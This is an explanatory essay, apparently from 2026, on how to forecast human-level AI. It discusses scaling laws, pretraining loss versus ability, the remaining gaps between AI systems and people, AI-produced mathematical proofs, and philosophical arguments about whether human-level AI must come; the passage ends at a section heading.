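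Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, on more than four times as much text, using the same amount of computing power. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and other much larger models on a wide range of tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 2020 result was wrong because it relied on measurements from early in training, which made large models trained for a short time look better than they were.

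Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss on text like that used in training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can know whether the word after "she ordered" will be "tea" or "coffee".
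- A (406.4) and α (0.34) describe the extra loss that comes from a model's limited size, and how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B (410.7) and β (0.28) do the same for limited training data.

The computing power needed, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × N × D. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs a hundred times as many:

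| | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Predicted total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) A hundredfold rise in computing power therefore halves the avoidable part of the loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 18%.

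This improvement may matter more than its size suggests, because it is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to guess once the reader knows the method, but a few determine whether the answer is right. A model could get much better at predicting those few while its average hardly changed.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and found that the formula, with its published constants, fitted them badly. Their own fit gave E as 1.82, A as 482, α as 0.35, B as 2,085 and β as 0.37. With these constants, the same hundredfold rise takes the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.89, a smaller gain than with the original constants. The new constants support the paper's advice to developers better than the old ones did. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best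 ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant if α and β are about equal. The new values, 0.35 and 0.37, are closer to equal than the original 0.34 and 0.28.

Extrapolation is a separate problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 50 times more computing power. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. None of the models behind the original fit had much more than 16 billion parameters, so both columns of the table are extrapolations, and the second is a very long one.

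The law covers only pretraining and is now mostly of historical interest. Its rule of thumb, about 20 tokens for each parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company with millions of users also has to pay for every answer. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers train them on far more text than the rule recommends.

### From prediction error to ability

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. Forecasting a date for human-level AI would also require a formula relating loss to ability, and no accepted formula exists.

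Measuring how well people predict text also doesn't show what prediction loss a model would need to reach human-level AI. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token in ordinary web text, and they did worse than even small language models of the time. Those models were not human-level AI, so matching people's loss is not enough to reach it.

In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use this measure to set common limits, which none would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than prose, so the figures are much lower than Chinchilla's and not comparable with them. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*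 (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

In probability terms, GPT-4 typically gave the right token about 40%, and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs gave it about 47%. No one could have inferred from that rise alone that the later model would produce original mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 may turn out to be right, but no formula yet connects the scale to abilities, so the forecast rests on his judgement from watching earlier models improve.

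Anthropic's reply came on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the co-author of the 2020 scaling law published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not register anything that reinforcement learning adds. The clearest evidence is a set of models with similar losses and very different scores on a general index of ability that Anthropic uses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

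| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, an early reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have almost identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

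Kaplan also objected to a limit on loss because developers can shift the measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, and because the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply two companies' loss curves fall but not the loss values.

Kaplan's models show that loss alone does not determine ability. Loss can still matter, and Raschka finds it striking how well it still tracks the performance people notice in practice. Both can be true if reinforcement learning improves any base model a great deal and improves a better one even more.

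### Where the recent gains came from

Fleck told students in autumn 2025 that brute force might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's figures, which nobody outside the company had at the time, partly support that. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models still improved enormously, so nearly all of the gain must have come from later training and from reasoning at the time of use.

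The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, also fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The speedup came at about the time the leading companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, later broke the trend down by company. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write the code for new models. nostalgebraist suggests a more mundane explanation, that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The data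 are too sparse to show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for forecasts because a company can adopt a method only once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development might continue to do so.

Pretraining began to improve faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Gains therefore shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning only until the end of 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI has had gains from both.

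People disagree about why the loss began to fall so fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) tentatively suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If that is right, much of the drop is OpenAI catching up, and extending the steep part of the line for another three years would badly overestimate progress. Pachocki, who knows what OpenAI is working on, thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

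Broader measures of ability show no break in 2026 comparable to the sevenfold change in how fast prediction error falls. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer chains of reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports.

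In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate progress due to better text prediction from other progress. Ivanov measured how fast reasoning models with downloadable weights improve over time when the base model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, stays the same. They improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. By that estimate, about half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

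### "It only predicts text"

Pretraining a language model means training it to predict text, and some people reject human-level AI on that ground. Their argument holds only if a network trained this way can learn nothing more than which words tend to follow which.

Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token is not enough to rule out any particular ability. For example, there are more than eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so no body of text contains more than a tiny fraction of their products. A model that reliably continues "the product of these two numbers is" with the right digits must therefore have some procedure for multiplying. The training target specifies what the network has to get right, but not how the network computes it. A model can predict most tokens without such an elaborate procedure, often from shallow patterns, so researchers have to test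 each ability separately.

The description "predicts text" is also out of date. A model trained with reinforcement learning still produces one token at a time, but the training has adjusted it towards solutions that pass a check, whether or not anyone would have written them. The description then covers only the form of the output, as "produces characters" would for a mathematician who could communicate only by typing.

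A better version of the argument concerns what prediction rewards. If a passage was written by someone who is bad at arithmetic, the best prediction of the next token is the wrong answer. A pure predictor learns to reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge, and it learns little about things people seldom write down, such as how hard to press on a patient's abdomen. Reinforcement learning can correct this where a program can check the result. The hypothetical AI doctor could practise diagnosis on old cases, because later tests showed what was wrong with each patient. No program can mark how well it tells a family that a treatment has failed, so developers have to rely on ratings from people or another model, which can be wrong.

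This version gives a reason to expect uneven progress, faster in mathematics and programming than in work where answers are hard to check. To conclude that AI cannot be near human level, a sceptic would also have to show that skill in checkable tasks does not carry over to other tasks, and that developers cannot find other ways to train for them.

### "Scaling is enough"

Kaplan made a well-known case for optimism in a 2025 talk. *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, an unofficial summary, attributes progress mainly to predictable gains in performance as developers put more computing power and data into both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Some listeners go further and conclude that continued scaling must lead to human-level AI.

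The constant E in the Chinchilla formula is the lowest loss a model can reach in predicting text, however much computing power is used. This limit does not rule out reaching human-level AI by scaling. A model that came close to it would have to predict the next line of a proof or a diagnosis as well as the available information allowed, and would probably be better than people at a great deal of intellectual work.

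The computing power required is a more serious difficulty. According to the published constants, halving the avoidable loss takes about a hundred times more computing power, and halving it twice takes about ten thousand times more. Even if the formula holds, developers may not be able to supply enough chips, electricity and text. The argument also assumes that enough training of the present kind will improve AI systems at everything people can do, but some abilities, such as learning lasting new skills during use, may need a different design.

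OpenAI's record is evidence against the view that scaling alone is enough. If pretraining did stall for two years, as gw and the published curve suggest, a forecaster who relied on larger pretraining runs would have expected little progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. There was a great deal of progress, because researchers had found another method that worked, reinforcement learning. Defenders of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning also improves with scale, and so far it has. But "scaling" then means putting more resources into whatever works at the time, including methods not yet invented, and the Chinchilla law cannot predict when someone will invent them.

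## What present systems still do worse than people

Whether developers need another new method depends on what their systems still cannot do. Critics most often name five gaps: learning from a few examples, continuing to learn during use, completing long projects without supervision, working in the physical world, and getting easy things right every time. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, lists six problems, including several of these, and says language models have made no progress on any of them.

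### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to measure most of the gaps at once in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the field's best-known critics.

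They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. They left out physical abilities such as touch and movement. Each of the ten that remain is worth 10 points:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
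| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
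| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 of the induction points and the point for adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards and has to work out the rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". There is no official exam, and anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available.

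The total can mislead because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but they add the ten scores together. If the lowest score set the total, GPT-5 would get zero. They recommend reporting all ten scores and warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the weights, and the way the group adapted human tests to machines, were judgment calls.

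The scores also stop at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so solving a famous open problem would not have raised its total.

The 57% figure dates from autumn 2025. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, and there is much newer evidence for some of the ten abilities. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, used the old figures.

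Models can improve evenly at text tasks with checkable answers and still lag elsewhere. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared 19 models on five benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, so a model that did well on one usually did well on all of them. This result seems to contradict the uneven picture above, but the five benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, and none of them tests memory, sight or hearing.

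### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a program that masters a game after millions of practice rounds has shown skill but not much intelligence.

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, used the same idea to argue against near-term AGI. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II after imitating a large collection of human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compared this with a hypothetical professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of practice. Even with this large overestimate of human practice, the person learned more than 2,500 times as fast. Bouchard put the chance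 of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests this ability directly. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of possible actions, with no rules or stated goal. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and every action affects the score. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by those who finished.

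In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The same model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. OpenAI was puzzled by the low score and looked for the cause. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. With those changes, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

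The gap then closed within weeks. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in September came from a run with similar settings. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. By November GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and the best models from Google and Anthropic were above 97%.

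According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. Critics could object that special settings make the comparison unfair.

Cost has fallen too. Lehmann and colleagues ran a version of GPT-6.2 on all 25 public games for about $31, or a little over a dollar a game. Less than four months earlier, a perfect score had cost them $2,986. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 a game. Developers may have trained on the public games or on others like them, but Astra's result came from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

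The best systems need less practice at these games than most people do. A defender of Bouchard can answer that Astra had already trained on trillions of tokens before each game, while a person has only a few decades of life to draw on. If all of that counts as experience, people are still far more efficient. But for most practical purposes it shouldn't count in full, because a company pays for training once and every copy of the model benefits. An employer cares how much practice a trained system needs before it can do a new job.

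The games are small, though, with fixed rules and goals and no element of chance. ARC Prize itself says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The ability is also recent and confined to a few expensive models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored under 6% in October.

### Continual learning and lasting memory

A junior doctor who misreads a scan and is corrected will probably read the next one better. A language model's weights do not change while people use it, so it will repeat the mistake unless someone gives it a record of the correction.

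Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers this a central weakness. In a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Sutton and David Silver argued that the next large advances would come from agents that learn from their own experience over long periods, because there is a limit to what AI can learn from human data.

Hendrycks and colleagues test for lasting memory with ordinary requests. A user might ask the model to summarize the ending of a novel draft shared the day before, or to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of ten.

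Developers mainly get around the problem by putting a lot of past material into the model's input, or by storing it in a database and having software fetch whatever seems relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Very long inputs take a lot of computation and can overload the model, and the researchers expect this approach to fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

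Astra reached its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only when it could draw on its earlier reasoning. Under the standard set-up, it had only the notes it had chosen to keep, and it did much worse. For a game that ends after a few hundred moves, good records are a workaround nearly as useful as learning. They are less useful for skills that nobody can write down, such as surgery, where reading a surgeon's notes on a hundred operations would not enable someone to perform the next one.

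Releasing new models frequently helps only a little in keeping their knowledge current. OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within eleven weeks of each other, and each new version can include recent public knowledge, but none will include private information such as a recent decision by one firm's accounts department.

People disagree about whether continual learning requires a new design. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that it does, because no amount of imitation, reinforcement learning or long input can duplicate it. The comment quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who also doubts that developers can adapt today's later training stages for the purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more modest change, adding a small set of weights that keeps adjusting to new experience, and mention a 2021 technique for doing this. Getting it to work for months without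 the model losing older skills would still be an achievement, but it would not require abandoning present methods.

Of the five gaps, this one has the least evidence of closing. The only direct score is still the zero from October 2025, although better records have made the gap matter less.

### Long projects without supervision

Someone who runs a small shop orders stock, answers complaints, notices when a supplier has become unreliable and adjusts the orders when a product stops selling. Few of these tasks are hard on their own, but it is hard to do all of them for a year with nobody checking.

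Benchmarks cover much shorter work. OSWorld gives agents ordinary computer jobs, such as editing files and using several programs together. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but that is a different test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Astra also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work by typing commands, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. METR's time horizons, which track the length of task that models can finish, are based mostly on software tasks with a clear end.

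Length makes small error rates serious. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the project:

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never repairs a mistake | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| The agent repairs nine mistakes in ten | 90% | 37% |

These probabilities assume that mistakes are independent, which they rarely are. Still, the table shows why an agent that notices its own errors can handle much longer tasks without becoming more accurate at each step.

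AI agents have improved quickly at computer tasks with a definite result, but high scores on benchmarks of these tasks do not show that an agent could run a shop. None of the benchmarks lasts for months or leaves the agent to decide what the goal should be. Errors are also easier to notice in programming, where a failed test appears within seconds. A shopkeeper who annoys customers in March may not notice a problem until the accounts arrive in June, and even then may mistake the cause.

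### Physical work

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks text is the wrong place to start. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" proposes systems that learn a world model largely by observation. A world model is an internal model of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the results of an action before taking it. Bouchard makes the related point that no AI system learns from video the way language models learn from text. There may also be little relevant video to learn from, for example when a factory worker uses a tool that appears in hardly any videos.

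Robots are the clearest evidence that present systems still do some things worse than people. The AI Index gives their success rate on real household tasks as 12%. The rate is 89.4% on RLBench, which simulates a robot arm handling objects. Real objects are less predictable than simulated ones; a real drawer may stick, for example.

The same report also gives evidence of AI's successes. Researchers tested Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates video, on more than 18,000 videos and found that it could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without training on either task. Driverless cars are much further along. Waymo's cars reached about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, and Apollo Go, a Chinese service, completed 11 million driverless rides that year. Both services operate mostly in places with good weather, and people off-site can step in.

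Driving shows that developers can automate a demanding physical job with systems that learn far less efficiently than people. It also took a long time. Sebastian Thrun had worked on Stanford's self-driving cars before he taught the 2011 online course. If every physical job took fifteen years of separate engineering, machines would not do them all by 2036. Faster progress would need robots that transfer skills between jobs, and the 12% suggests that they did this poorly in 2025.

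How much this matters depends on the definition, since HLMI includes physical skill and the AGI of Hendrycks and colleagues does not.

### Reliability on easy tasks

In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Around the same time, the best model on the ClockBench benchmark read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The AI Index reports both results as an example of "jagged intelligence". The clock score predates the models of autumn 2026, which may well do better.

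Inventing facts is a more serious failing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 none of the four points they allot to avoiding it. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, GPT-5.5 led several important benchmarks in spring 2026 but was poor at distinguishing what it knew from what it did not. In the AI Index's tests of tax, mortgage, corporate finance and legal work, the leading models scored between 60% and 90%, and even a 10% error rate would be too high for a professional accountant.

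Marcus has argued for years that such errors have a common cause. At a conference in December 2025, he said that language models lack world models and that telling them not to hallucinate does not stop them (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

In an older exchange, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* pointed out that later versions of GPT soon gave correct answers to most of the examples Marcus had listed as flaws. Marcus replied that newer models had simply learned from more data about how people use words, and that the underlying problem remained. A list of failures is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit, since the next model may fix every item on it, but those fixes are also weak evidence that the underlying problem is gone. A better measure would be how often models fail on easy questions that nobody has published before.

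Some apparent failures come from flaws in the test. One review in the AI Index found that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, were invalid.

People are unreliable too, so organisations check their work. A company can do the same with AI wherever checking takes less effort than doing the job. Much work therefore doesn't require perfect reliability from AI. A family doctor's work still does, because the person checking would need to examine the patient again.

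### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, followed in November, also produced with AI. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the answer "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

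These results refute one of Bouchard's main arguments, because the proofs were not in any training text. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, despite trillions of words of output. Bouchard argued that this showed models barely generalise beyond their training data, and that more scaling would not help.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method for its Navier–Stokes proof after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). Even if Buckmaster is right, completing the proof took more than recalling an existing one.

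An inefficient system can still finish first if a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which is roughly a century of nonstop work for one agent. Bouchard would call this inefficient, and it was, but it took less than four days.

Mathematics suits this approach unusually well. A proof checker can confirm each step, so a project can recover from any number of mistakes. Everything relevant can be written down, so records are a good substitute for memory. The work involves no physical tasks and no customers. The results are strong evidence of original reasoning, but they are not evidence for or against any of those other abilities.

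Anyone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could surely tell the time and remember yesterday's conversation. But an AI model can be good at mathematics and still misread a clock or be unable to manage a shop, so sceptics and enthusiasts can both be misled if they judge a model's other abilities from a single result. The abilities may also belong to different models. The AGI Society points out that an unreleased OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and the public model, Astra, helped to verify it.

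### A new idea or more of the same

Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. ARC Prize (2025) agreed in December that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI".

Progress on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, complicates that view. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported a top score of 24% in the 2025 contest. That year's main theme was the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution, then repeatedly tests and revises it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%. Teams had improved methods already in use. The winning programs can all run offline, so none depends on calling a leading company's model.

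Marcus's favoured new idea is to give neural networks explicit world models made of symbols and rules. ARC Prize noticed that Astra did something like this by itself while playing. It wrote down objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". According to a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus found this "extraordinarily vindicating".

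He may be right about what a capable system needs, but this is not good evidence that developers must build it in. Lehmann and colleagues compared agents that built an executable model of each game with agents that reasoned without one. With the newest language models, every version averaged at least 98.68 out of 100, and building a model mainly reduced the number of actions the agents took.

Symbolic methods are much cheaper than large language models. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. GPT-6.2 reaches 95.8% on the same benchmark but costs far more.

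Outsiders can't easily judge how new the methods behind the leading models are. ARC Prize called Astra a step change, and the AI Index notes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent.

The gaps have shrunk most in unfamiliar games, computer jobs and proofs, where an agent can practise cheaply and a program can score each attempt. These conditions suit reinforcement learning. Practising household work is slow and expensive, and privacy keeps recordings of psychotherapy, one of Bouchard's examples, scarce. Extending the same methods might eventually be enough for these tasks, but only if developers find substitutes for the missing practice, such as better simulations or skills that transfer from other work.

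Lasting memory is the gap most likely to need a new idea, because enlarging a model with fixed weights does not let it update them. Bouchard writes that nobody has any idea when AI will learn properly from video, and nobody knows when the memory problem will be solved either. But someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved cannot also be more than 99.9% sure that it won't be solved by 2032.

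## Arguments that human-level AI must come, and arguments that it cannot come soon

Some philosophers and scientists have tried to settle the question from general facts, such as that the brain is a physical system or that some problems would take any computer far too long to solve. These arguments hardly depend on the latest benchmark scores, and both sides of the debate still use versions from 2010.

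### Copying the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote out two arguments for human-level AI premise by premise, so that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. "AI" in these arguments means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is a lower bar than HLMI. The main argument concerns emulating a brain, which means simulating what goes on inside it closely enough that the simulation behaves in roughly the same way:

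1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supports the first premise from biology, arguing that every organ, including the brain, seems to be a complex system of parts that obey physical laws. He supports the second by pointing out that a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that people understand biological machines better all the time. The third is nearly true by definition, because a copy that behaves like a person can do what a person does.

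Critics have attacked each premise. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, thinks no ordinary computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system that relies on unusual quantum processes, so engineers could build a machine that uses those processes too. The philosopher John Searle argued that a perfect emulation might have no mind at all. Chalmers avoids this objection by judging intelligence only by behaviour, which is also the standard used in the definitions of HLMI and AGI. Another possibility is that something non-physical acts on the brain and cannot be copied. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter closed.

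Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. His later paper *The Singularity: A Reply* gives a rough timetable for reaching human-level AI by simulating the brain. People should be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by about 2100. Another century should be enough for the remaining structure of the brain, and a century after that for the body and its surroundings. That puts human-level AI at about 2300, on assumptions Chalmers considers conservative. But his own forecast in 2010 put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

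A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to slow or halt the research. If well-funded researchers worked on the problem in peace for several centuries and made no progress, no defeater would explain the failure, and the argument would be wrong. Chalmers accepts that nothing in the study of AI can rule defeaters out, so his conclusion is weaker than a claim that human-level AI is inevitable.

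Igor Aleksander, an engineer and one of the commentators, objected that existing AI was still very far from human level. Chalmers answered that this might cast doubt on human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but hardly within centuries. The answer is fair, but it means that enthusiasts cannot use the argument to predict a date for human-level AI from the present state of research.

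### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. Evolution had no foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

The argument's two premises do not show how much faster than evolution engineers can work. If evolution needed 500 million years, engineers working a million times as fast would need 500 years, and engineers working 50 million times as fast would need ten.

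Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler objection to the evolutionary argument. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them. Human existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because people would find that they had evolved whether it was easy or almost impossible. Octopuses are better evidence, because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans. Chalmers took the objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

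### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom has also proposed a broader principle, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and elsewhere. According to the EA Forum's article on the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, unless they stop developing science and technology. Since brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence, the conjecture implies that human-level AI will come one day if research continues.

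The same reasoning applies to a spacecraft that could carry people to another star. Physics seems to allow one, but that doesn't mean it will leave by 2036. Borretti complained about this kind of claim, that something will inevitably happen "eventually", with no number of years given. The principle is also only a conjecture, and a technology could be possible but always cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

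Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments are consistent with human-level AI not arriving until 2250, so predicting an earlier date requires other evidence. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, based partly on trends in computer hardware, but he later abandoned the estimate. Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, which in 2010 nobody had come close to doing.

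### Walsh and Larson against inevitability

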